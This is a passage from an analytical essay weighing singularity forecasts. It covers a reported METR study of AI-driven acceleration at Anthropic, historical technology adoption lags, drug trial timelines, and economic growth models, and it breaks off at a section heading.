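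Workers' estimates of how much AI helps them vary widely. METR's *Featured Research* reports that 349 technical workers surveyed said AI tools had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, though METR gives reasons to doubt even that increase. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model said in October that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees answered quickly and because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company equally fast.

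The 12-fold speedup is compatible with a much smaller overall gain. If 55 per cent of the work at a company ran 12 times faster and the rest ran at the old speed, the company as a whole would work about twice as fast. Making that 55 per cent instantaneous would raise the overall speedup to only about 2.2 times. Further large gains would have to come from speeding up the other 45 per cent, such as choosing what to study or waiting for experiments.

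### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on how fast a whole company is progressing comes from a study METR published on 5 November 2026. Four of its researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, changes in algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, the amount of code written, and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

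METR estimates that Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to the study, as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it did "between October 2023 and October 2025". Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

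Someone who could study only released models would have found a smaller change. The Indian Express reports that three of the models behind the estimate finished training between July and October and that none of the three had been released. Anthropic had estimated about 1.7 times in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and including the newer models raised the estimate to 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that, from public models alone, one could have argued for one jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress.

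METR is confident that training runs didn't grow faster than before, so extra computing power for training can't explain the acceleration. It attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, instead of twice that pace. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration started.

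AI was mostly helping people rather than replacing them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said METR believed AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

METR saw no evidence that bottlenecks in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. This finding worries forecasters most, and it partly answers Thorstad, though it covers only one year and one company. METR isn't confident in it because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information.

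All of these estimates could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI has improved most. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make any later pace look fast. The estimates could instead be too low if AI is about to take over more of the research.

### Why double speed is not yet a runaway loop

METR compared the pace of AI development before and after October 2025. An intelligence explosion requires development to keep accelerating because of the AI it produces, and comparing two periods can't show whether that is happening.

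Anthropic now makes about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. If this was a one-time increase to a new steady pace, the next sixteen years will bring as much progress as 32 years at the old pace, which would be a lot, but would not be a singularity.

Suppose instead that progress has just reached twice its old pace, and that the pace doubles again with every two years' worth of progress at the old pace. The next two years' worth would take just under nine months, the two after that just over four months, and so on. These times add up to about 17 months, so the calculated pace would become infinite in spring 2028. METR's headline figure is compatible with both calculations. Forecasters who expect an explosion within a year or two are assuming something like the second. Under the first, even Kurzweil's date of 2045 looks optimistic.

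A one-time speedup is quite possible. When a company gives its researchers a much better tool, research effort rises once. Progress speeds up, then gradually slows as new ideas get harder to find, unless an even better tool arrives in time. People can also cause such a speedup without help from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence in April of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models show that one invention can make a trend steeper, but the first of them appeared in 2024, so they don't simply explain what changed at Anthropic a year later.

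Faster growth in total revenue can also mislead. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Revenue matters to the loop because it pays for computers. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Growth in the total sped up largely because Anthropic came to make up more of it, which would have happened even if both companies had kept growing at the same rates.

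Better evidence of a runaway loop would be a series of speed-ups, each following a new generation of AI, at a company whose staff and computing power weren't growing any faster. If, by late 2027, one year brought as much progress as three or four years did at the old pace, that would be hard to explain as a one-time speed-up. METR's data end too soon to show this, but it attributes a growing share of the acceleration to AI, as one would expect early in such a loop.

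### What outsiders cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers can see the conclusion that no serious obstacle is in sight for a year, but not the reasons for it. They also can't work out f + l for Anthropic without figures on research effort and algorithmic progress over time. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Even with the full data, METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to fit the evidence together.

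McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said revealing what drives the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and show other developers how to go faster. That may well be true, but Anthropic is about to sell its shares to the public for the first time, so one would expect it to give this answer anyway.

The selection of evidence could bias the result in either direction, since Anthropic might benefit from appearing to progress quickly to investors or slowly to regulators. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August public risk report and said that it "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on AI companies for access to their models and data. This dependence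 is a reason for caution, though METR's criticism of the August report suggests that it was not merely trying to please Anthropic.

Access may improve. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, office space and tools comparable to those of its own risk staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish their assessments without prior approval, with redactions limited to matters such as customer data and some details of model design. McCandlish also promised Anthropic's own analysis of its speed "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

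Many forecasters shortened their timelines at once. Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, wrote that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen in 2027 after all, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that a disaster within six months would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Cotra said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. One sceptic of an intelligence explosion replied that the report "is missing too much". Cotra also called for far more and far better concrete evidence.

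Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that an AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and would be surprised not to see something close to it by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. He thinks some people are overreacting and others should have changed their minds months earlier, when the companies were already describing the same thing. But the METR study surprised informed people. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Their surprise is a reason to take the measured acceleration seriously. The new forecast dates are weaker evidence, because many of them are reactions to one study whose most important pages are redacted.

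## How fast would new capabilities spread through the economy?

An AI company can start using a new model on the day it finishes training. Hospitals, banks and building firms take longer, and most of life changes only once they adopt it. Singularity-style forecasts assume that the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its wide use, will be a few years at most. For earlier technologies it was usually decades.

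### From a working model to a changed workplace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, divide the process into four stages in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns them into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through the economy as people rearrange their work around it. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention doesn't automatically speed up the rest.

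Narayanan's slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology* uses programming as an example of how a new capability spreads. The language model is the invention, and the AI code editor is the product. Early adopters make simple apps for themselves, and in the final stage software becomes extremely personalized. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly quotes a description of that stage, in which developers sit down with each client and generate software on the spot for one company or even one person. Narayanan expects this to take decades and thinks the timing depends little on how fast AI progresses.

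A hospital could buy an AI tool for writing up consultations within months. Letting AI read scans without a radiologist would take much longer, because the hospital would have to change what its staff do and how it bills for the work.

### Electric motors and the factory floor

The economic historian Paul David (1990) wrote the best-known study of this kind of delay. Power stations were running in New York and London by the early 1880s. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3 per cent of homes had electric light. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50 per cent.

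The delay had more to do with buildings than with motors. According to the History News Network, one huge engine in a steam-powered factory drove the whole production line through belts, so owners stacked the work on several floors around it. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric one and kept the belts, which changed little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Factories could then spread out on one floor, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one for repair without stopping the rest. Companies had little reason to scrap a serviceable old factory, so the new layout spread largely at the pace of new construction.

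Productivity therefore jumped only in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations. David calculated that growth in motor capacity could statistically account for about half of that decade's acceleration in manufacturing productivity. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that electrified factories in a wide range of industries saved on buildings and equipment as well as labour.

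Counting forty years from the release of ChatGPT, to 2062, gives a poor forecast because electricity needed power stations and wires, while AI reached people through phones and computers they already owned. David's point about the cost of abandoning arrangements that still work does apply to AI. A bank's procedures, old software and job descriptions are the equivalent of the belts and the multi-storey factory.

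### Adoption lags in 166 countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, covers 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003, so its findings don't depend on a single, possibly unusual, technology or country. Because records rarely show when a country first used a technology, Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from the shape of the growth curve. Use rises steeply at first and then more slowly, so the bend in a country's curve indicates how long ago use began.

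On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag has shrunk from more than a century for steam and motor ships to about fifteen years for personal computers and less than ten for the internet. Anyone who forecasts AI's effects from the 45-year average would be ignoring the main trend in the data.

However, the estimates concern when a country starts using a technology, not when most of its people use it. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they start using new technologies but falling further behind in how intensively they use them. AI fits the first half of this pattern well, since in most countries anyone with an internet connection could try ChatGPT within months of its release. How intensively people will use AI remains uncertain.

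### Users, firms and output in 2026

By 2026, less than four years after its release, ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users, or one person in seven. No earlier general-purpose technology spread so fast. But a person counts as a user after a single request, which requires no permission, budget or training.

The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have recently used AI. The share answering yes rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to an August 2026 article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. If adoption follows a logistic curve, the ratio of users to non-users grows at a constant rate, here about 45 per cent a year, and half of US firms will be using AI around the end of 2029. The same calculation gives only 16 per cent a year for electric motors, which went from 5 to 50 per cent in twenty years. This comparison overstates how much faster AI is spreading,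 because David's figures measured motors' share of all factory power, while the Census figure fully counts a firm that uses AI only to draft a few letters.

Bigger companies are further along in adopting AI. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of all respondents who reported any effect on operating earnings stayed at 37 per cent. That share is higher than the Census figure because the two surveys cover different populations, and most American businesses are small. The benefits may still have grown, because the share would not change if a company that already reported an effect tripled its gain.

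Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied AI's effect on both writing code and releasing software. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that they found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding increase in downloads. The smaller rise in releases isn't surprising, because people still have to decide what to make, test it and fix it. If coding were a third of the work of producing software, doing it 2.8 times as fast would let developers finish only about 27 per cent more software in the same time. Downloads are also limited by how much time people have for new apps, which doesn't increase when developers write them faster.

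These figures are consistent with one another. Individuals adopt AI quickly because it costs them almost nothing. Firms are slower because they must fit it into shared work. Total output responds more slowly still because it depends on the steps AI hasn't changed. Reorganising can lower measured productivity at first, since a firm pays for training and redesign before it sees the gains. Economists call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve.

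In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a November talk to historians, Lee Vinsel (2026) called the way people are taking up generative AI "the most normal way imaginable". That fits what firms are doing, but not how fast individuals have taken up chatbots. Better models alone don't remove firms' hesitation. After METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (2026) pointed out that such a result wouldn't persuade American companies to hand over control.

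### Two views of the same limits

Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative effects to take decades. They call AI a "normal" technology, a term they also apply to electricity and the internet, so it doesn't mean trivial. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives a simplified version of their thesis, which is that a long chain of causes connects a more capable model to a change in society, and that the benefits and harms come when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. They add that the thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the system. *AGI is not a milestone* makes the same argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most of what people can. On this view, announcing AGI would change nothing immediately, because industries would still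 need many complementary innovations to make good use of it.

Their emphasis has since changed. In April 2025 they called the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent and rejected scenarios of very fast progress. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organization whose work will include measuring progress towards AI that improves itself. They now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also put more weight on reforming institutions, which they value for their stability but do not want to preserve unchanged. They still think people and organizations will change more slowly than the technology, and that this will determine the pace of change.

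Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, is the best statement of the opposing view, partly because it takes the limits seriously. Amodei asks how much extra intelligence actually helps with a task, and lists five things that can hold it back:

- Cells, animals, machines and people work at their own speeds.
- Some questions need data that nobody has collected.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
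- Laws, habits and the need for consent restrict what anyone may do.
- Physical laws forbid some things altogether.

Even so, he expects powerful AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He argues that a few broad advances, such as cheap genome sequencing and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drive much of biology's progress. The same scientists often make several of these advances, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Millions of AI systems with that skill could therefore produce such advances ten times as often. But scientists who have made one great discovery also get more money, better equipment and the best students, so their later successes don't reflect skill alone.

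Kapoor and colleagues group predictions of a compressed century with views that often ignore organizational and regulatory bottlenecks. This is unfair to Amodei, who discusses them at length. He and his critics agree that the bottlenecks exist and that AI could become extremely capable, but they disagree about whether more capable AI will shorten the delay between a discovery and its use. Amodei thinks the bottlenecks severely limit what intelligence can do at first, but that it gets around more of them over time. Narayanan and Kapoor think a better model could not remove many of them, because they aren't technical problems, and that some should stay because they let people control what AI does.

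The disagreement is smaller outside medicine. Amodei is less confident that AI can bring rapid economic growth to poor countries than that it can invent new treatments, because growth requires more people's cooperation. Narayanan said in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* that the changes would take "decades, not months or years". That could mean two decades, only four years longer than a sixteen-year forecast.

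### One drug's path to patients

Most of the development time for rentosertib, the AI-designed lung drug, came after the design stage. Design took eighteen months, when it would usually have taken around four years. Results from the first trial to suggest that the drug might work came another three and three-quarter years later.

Patients in that trial took the drug for only 12 weeks. The rest of the time went on animal safety studies, smaller trials in healthy people, getting permissions, finding patients and hospitals, and analysing the data. The results were encouraging. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out about 20 less.

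A drug for this disease normally then needs a much larger trial. Nintedanib, an older treatment, went through two with 1,066 patients in all, who each took part for 52 weeks. They began in 2011 and reported in 2014, and US regulators approved the drug that October. If rentosertib's final stage took the same three and a half years, the whole path would look like this:

| Stage | Years | Does AI shorten it? |
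|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing the molecule | 1.5 | Yes, by about 2.5 years |
| Safety studies and early trials | 3.75 | Slightly so far |
| Large trials and approval | 3.5 | Slightly so far |

AI would have cut the total from about eleven and a quarter years to eight and three quarters. Making the design stage instantaneous would save only another year and a half.

Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. His statistical reasoning is sound, because the number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of the effect's size, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Better predictions would also help by keeping hopeless drugs out of trials, where about nine in ten candidates now fail. But a stronger drug doesn't shorten a year of follow-up or make side effects that take five years to develop appear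 any sooner.

He also cites the Covid-19 vaccines. Moderna designed its vaccine within days in January 2020, and US regulators authorized it in December. It helped that the vaccine worked extremely well, but the speed also depended on governments paying for production before the results were known, companies overlapping stages they normally run one after another, and the pandemic quickly infecting enough people in the placebo group. Most of that took money and political will. This supports the view of Kapoor and colleagues that the right response to slow trials is to ask how institutions could test drugs faster, including by computer simulation.

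For medicine as a whole, a seven-year wait for each drug doesn't reduce the number that eventually arrive, because companies can test many at once. If AI produced good candidates ten times as fast, patients would see no change for seven years, and then new treatments would arrive at ten times the old rate, provided there were enough doctors and volunteers for the extra trials. Patients would get at most the first three years' candidates within Amodei's 5 to 10 years, and nine years' worth within sixteen. A sixteen-year forecast could therefore come true with clinical trials as long as they are now, but Amodei's faster one would require much shorter trials.

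### Ten steps to 2043

Ari Allyn-Feuer, who works on AI in the drug industry, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, tried to quantify all these obstacles in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. This definition excludes an AI system that outperforms every scientist but is expensive to run, as well as cheap software that can do most office jobs but not plumbing.

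They list ten things that must happen, estimate the probability of each given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. The last column gives the running product.

| Required step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns new tasks faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 per human-equivalent hour | 16% | 3.8% |
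| Companies build cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

The method is useful because people who imagine a vivid future tend to forget how many separate things have to go right. Businesses successfully use the same arithmetic to estimate how many website visitors will buy something. But multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a small number, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit, so even modest pessimism about each step makes the final estimate very low. Their average step has a probability of about 58 per cent. Ten steps at 80 per cent would give 11 per cent, and ten at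 90 per cent would give 35 per cent.

Critics mainly object that the steps depend on one another. Two events that each have a probability of 50 per cent will both happen a quarter of the time if they are unrelated, but half the time if they always occur together. Better algorithms make AI cheaper to run, which attracts the investment that builds chip factories. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they allowed for this. Their 46 per cent for chips and power, for example, is much higher than it would be in a world without promising AI. The reply is fair, but it is hard to allow for dependence consistently. Much of their worry about war concerns Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from, and a world that has already expanded chip production massively would probably depend on Taiwan less.

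A chain of required steps also ignores the possibility that strength in one step can make up for weakness in another. A country that is short of chips can still succeed if it has excellent algorithms, and a country with weaker algorithms can succeed if it has plenty of chips. Similarly, if five exam papers count towards one total, a candidate can get an above-average total without an above-average mark on every paper. If the chance of an above-average mark on each paper is one half, multiplying the five chances gives about 3 per cent, but the chance of an above-average total is about 50 per cent.

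The table also includes shocks that slow AI down but none that speed it up. One critic added three: an international race, an expensive AGI that makes the missing breakthroughs, and an economic boom that pays for everything. Giving each a 5 per cent chance raises the final estimate from 0.4 to about 14 per cent, and giving each a 1 per cent chance raises it to about 3 per cent. Sanders called including them "very reasonable" and agreed that they lead to much higher numbers. Since three omitted possibilities can change the forecast thirtyfold, it isn't a reliable guide to whether the chance is below 1 per cent.

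Events since 2023 have mostly affected the estimates for the steps that involve thinking. AI agents can now finish a week's worth of programming, so the 60 per cent estimate for the algorithms looks low, although models still do badly at open-ended research. Progress in learning is more mixed. Reinforcement learning has worked very well on tasks that a computer can check, but Sanders was mainly concerned with learning from the physical world, where practice is slow and mistakes are expensive. His example was the self-driving car, which now operates as a taxi in several American cities but took much longer to get there than its developers had promised.

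The 16 per cent figure for cost now looks the least accurate. It rested on an estimate that matching the human brain would take an enormous amount of computing. In METR's 2025 study of time horizons, most successful runs by AI agents cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have cost. The price is already well below the target for tasks AI can do, but nobody knows what it would be for tasks AI can't do yet.

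Robots have changed less. Sanders argued in 2023 that many intelligent people around the world would steer a robot remotely for low pay, yet hardly any company employs them to do so, which suggests that the robots' bodies, and not only their software, aren't good enough. Spending on chips and power has risen steeply, which makes it more likely that their supply will expand enough. The risk that war, pandemic or depression will derail AI within the forecast's twenty years has fallen only slightly, because a few of those years have passed without it happening.

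If the first three steps now deserve 90, 70 and 70 per cent and the other seven are unchanged, the product rises from 0.4 to 4.6 per cent. With these illustrative figures, most of the remaining doubt in the table comes from robots, factories, politics and war. The strict definition also matters more, because AI that did most office work but no plumbing by 2042 would fail the paper's test and still change most people's lives.

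### Can AI do the work of its own adoption?

George Hotz argues in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026) that physical delays would slow the spread of new capabilities. He was responding to *AI 2040*, a scenario with data centres in the ocean. Hotz's company, comma, sells a driver-assistance device about as complicated as a phone. In practice, he writes, suppliers send the wrong part, the right part fails after twenty minutes, or a chip warps in the soldering oven. Shipping from China takes three weeks, regardless of the sender's intelligence. Making a chip takes three months with little human involvement, so replacing people with AI wouldn't speed it up.

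Hotz's argument is convincing against a transformation within weeks, but a three-month chipmaking process still fits into sixteen years 64 times. Chip companies bring out a new generation only every year or two, so most of the wait comes from designing, testing and preparing for production, and AI may be able to speed up some of that work. The three months also don't limit how many chips a factory makes, because it always has thousands in progress. Making many more requires new factories, which take years to build. Hotz notes that the three weeks at sea are partly a choice, because a company in a hurry can pay for air freight. His strongest point is that nobody can predict the many small faults from a desk. Somebody has to handle the actual part each time, so robots are important here too.

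The best reply to sceptics of fast adoption is that a sufficiently capable AI system, unlike the electric motor, could help companies reorganise around it. It could study a company's records, propose a new way of working, write the connecting software and train the staff. Dwarkesh Patel argued in late 2025 that truly humanlike AI workers would be easier to bring into a company than people, because they could read all of its documents in minutes and one could pass its skills to the rest. He concluded that adoption is slow mostly because the models still lack important abilities.

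Patel's argument explains some of the 2026 evidence better than institutional inertia does. Software companies are eager to adopt AI and face few regulations, yet releases rose much less than coding did, apparently because the tools can do only part of the job. If so, adoption could speed up sharply once AI can do the rest, and today's figures would be a poor guide to the 2030s.

But some delays would remain even if AI systems could do the work. A bank that trusts its AI completely still needs its regulator's agreement, and a hospital needs someone who is legally responsible for a patient. Competition may reduce some of these delays, as it did with electricity. Old factories were slow to replace their drive belts, but new ones could be built for electric power, and a new company could likewise organize itself around AI from the start. Such companies would move fastest in fields such as software,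 where customers can switch easily and nobody needs a licence. They would move slowest in health care, schools, construction and government, which make up much of daily life.

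## Would the benefits be without limit?

Even if AI does reach hospitals, schools and building sites, a singularity-style forecast still depends on its fourth premise, that more capability will keep making life better without reaching a limit.

### What the forecasters promise

Kurzweil promises the greatest benefits. According to *Singularity draft review* (Quiggin 2005), by the Australian economist John Quiggin, Kurzweil predicts in his 2005 book that tiny robots in the bloodstream will greatly lengthen people's lives, and that people will eventually escape death by uploading themselves into computers.

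Altman's essay "The Gentle Singularity" is vaguer. He expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and reasons that people could in theory have anything else if they had plenty of both and good government. He admits that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but thinks the world will get rich fast enough to try policies that nobody could consider before. Musk has said work will become optional within ten to twenty years. Marcus says that Musk and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis keep insisting that AI will naturally lead to an age of abundance.

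The most exact promise comes from *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026 by the group behind *AI 2027*. Its "Plan A" is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, but the effects it depicts once governments have adopted the plan are predictions, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* website. The growth figures are therefore conditional forecasts. In a footnote, the world's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces in a year, grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or 70 per cent a year. American output grows by a bit over 80 per cent a year from 2033 to 2039, according to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, even though governments let the number of robots grow only fourfold a year. The reviewer finds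 these figures high and guesses 30 to 60 per cent.

Tom Cunningham (2025) lists published estimates of how much AI will add to growth, ranging from 0.15 to 30 per cent. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), by the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas, collects some of the boldest forecasts. Amodei has spoken of 10 to 15 per cent a year, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner of 30 per cent or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Musk endorsed the advice. Moll and Imas themselves consider 4 to 5 per cent a reasonable baseline for the next ten to fifteen years. For comparison, Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that the US economy has grown by roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years.

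Economists' growth forecasts are cautious even when they assume extraordinarily capable machines. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they considered a scenario in which, by 2030, AI could match highly competent chief executives and robots could do every task in an autonomous factory. They gave this a 14 per cent chance. If it happened, the median economist expected growth of 3.5 per cent a year, which would make the US economy only 25 per cent larger in 2050 than it would otherwise be.

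| Growth per year | Source | Size after 16 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | US history | 1.4 |
| 3.5% | Economists, if AI advances rapidly | 1.7 |
| 4–5% | Moll and Imas | 1.9–2.2 |
| 10–15% | Amodei | 4.6–9.4 |
| 30% | Aschenbrenner | 67 |
| 80% | *AI 2040*, for the US | 12,000 |
| 100% | Douglas and Musk | 66,000 |

No forecast in the table has the highest growth rates lasting all sixteen years. *AI 2040* projects seven years of growth at 80 per cent, which would multiply output about 61-fold. Still, the survey shows that economists and AI forecasters disagree both about how capable AI will become and about how very capable AI would affect an economy.

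### How one scarce input holds back the rest

Suppose that output Y depends equally on two inputs. A is something AI makes plentiful, such as analysis or software. B is something that stays scarce, such as the hours of people who must check, decide or build. Economists often write this as

Y = [½A^((s−1)/s) + ½B^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

The number s is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At s = 0.5 the inputs are poor substitutes, like flour and ovens, and the formula simplifies to 2/(1/A + 1/B). At s = 2 they are good substitutes, and it becomes ((√A + √B)/2)². In the table, B stays at 1 while A increases.

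| A | Output, s = 0.5 | Output, s = 1 | Output, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 1,000 | 250,000 |

If A is a poor substitute for B, a thousandfold increase in A only doubles output, and another thousandfold increase adds almost nothing, so further growth has to come from B. If A is a good substitute, the first thousandfold increase raises output 266-fold.

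Computing looks more like the first case so far. Jones points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but someone must still choose which matrix to invert. Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, makes the same point about a roughly ten-billion-fold gain in computing power, which mattered a lot but didn't fundamentally change human existence.

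The ceiling rises as less of the work needs B. It is tenfold when a tenth of the work needs B, as in Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks, and a hundredfold when a hundredth does. If none of the work needs B, there is no ceiling. (People freed from the automated tasks could also help with the rest, which would raise the ceiling further.) This is why Jones expects the large gains to come late, after machines have taken over the vast majority of these "weak links". For the same reason, forecasters who expect machines to do 99 per cent of all work and those who expect 90 per cent can differ tenfold on how rich the world will be.

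### What growth theory allows

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed this reasoning in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They treat AI as the latest stage of the automation that began with the Industrial Revolution. In one version of their model, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, and growth stays steady indefinitely. Automated goods become so cheap that people spend a shrinking share of their income on them, as happened with food. The tasks that resist automation take a growing share, so progress depends mostly on whatever is essential but hard to improve.

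The same theory allows for a singularity. If machines do every task in making goods, the growth rate can rise without limit, though output remains finite at every date. If machines do every task in research as well, output can reach infinity at a finite date. When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, both results require machines to take over even the last task.

Poor substitution between tasks doesn't rule out very fast growth over a few years. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5, the pessimistic value in the table above. They note that published estimates fall on both sides of 1. In their "extreme" scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and US growth reaches 15 per cent a year. In their "modest" scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6 per cent higher than it would be without AI.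 They don't assign probabilities to either scenario.

The feedback loop in AI research contributes little to these results. Faster research adds well under 1 per cent to labour productivity by 2030 in every scenario, because research still needs physical work. Korinek and colleagues consider this a lower bound, since their model leaves out robots and some of the ways in which research and automation speed each other up. The small contribution is notable because Anthropic's own institute published the paper, and the feedback loop is the mechanism that most worries people at Anthropic.

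### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, looked for signs of an economic singularity in the statistics. In a paper first circulated in 2015, he describes the singularity as a boundary that computing and AI might cross, after which growth would keep accelerating. Whether this boundary exists depends on how well information can replace ordinary inputs, which is what s measures in the example above.

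Nordhaus couldn't measure that directly, so he worked out what else to expect if the economy were approaching the boundary. Consumers would be spending a rising share of their money on information goods as these get cheaper. Firms would be replacing workers with computers and software, so a growing share of income would go to the owners of capital. Productivity growth would be speeding up.

Most of the tests were negative. Productivity growth had slowed, and consumers had not shifted their spending towards the goods whose prices fell fastest. Two tests were positive, because capital's share of income had risen slowly and computers and software made up more of the capital. If those trends continued, the economy would cross the boundary in about a century, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

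His data predate chatbots, and an AI system that can do a whole job replaces a worker far better than a spreadsheet does. A century-long extrapolation of a slow trend also can't predict such a change. But the tests are useful because anyone can repeat them. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, workers' share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent in four years. A fall that steep would show up in the national accounts while the acceleration was still under way.

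### Quiggin's knife-edge

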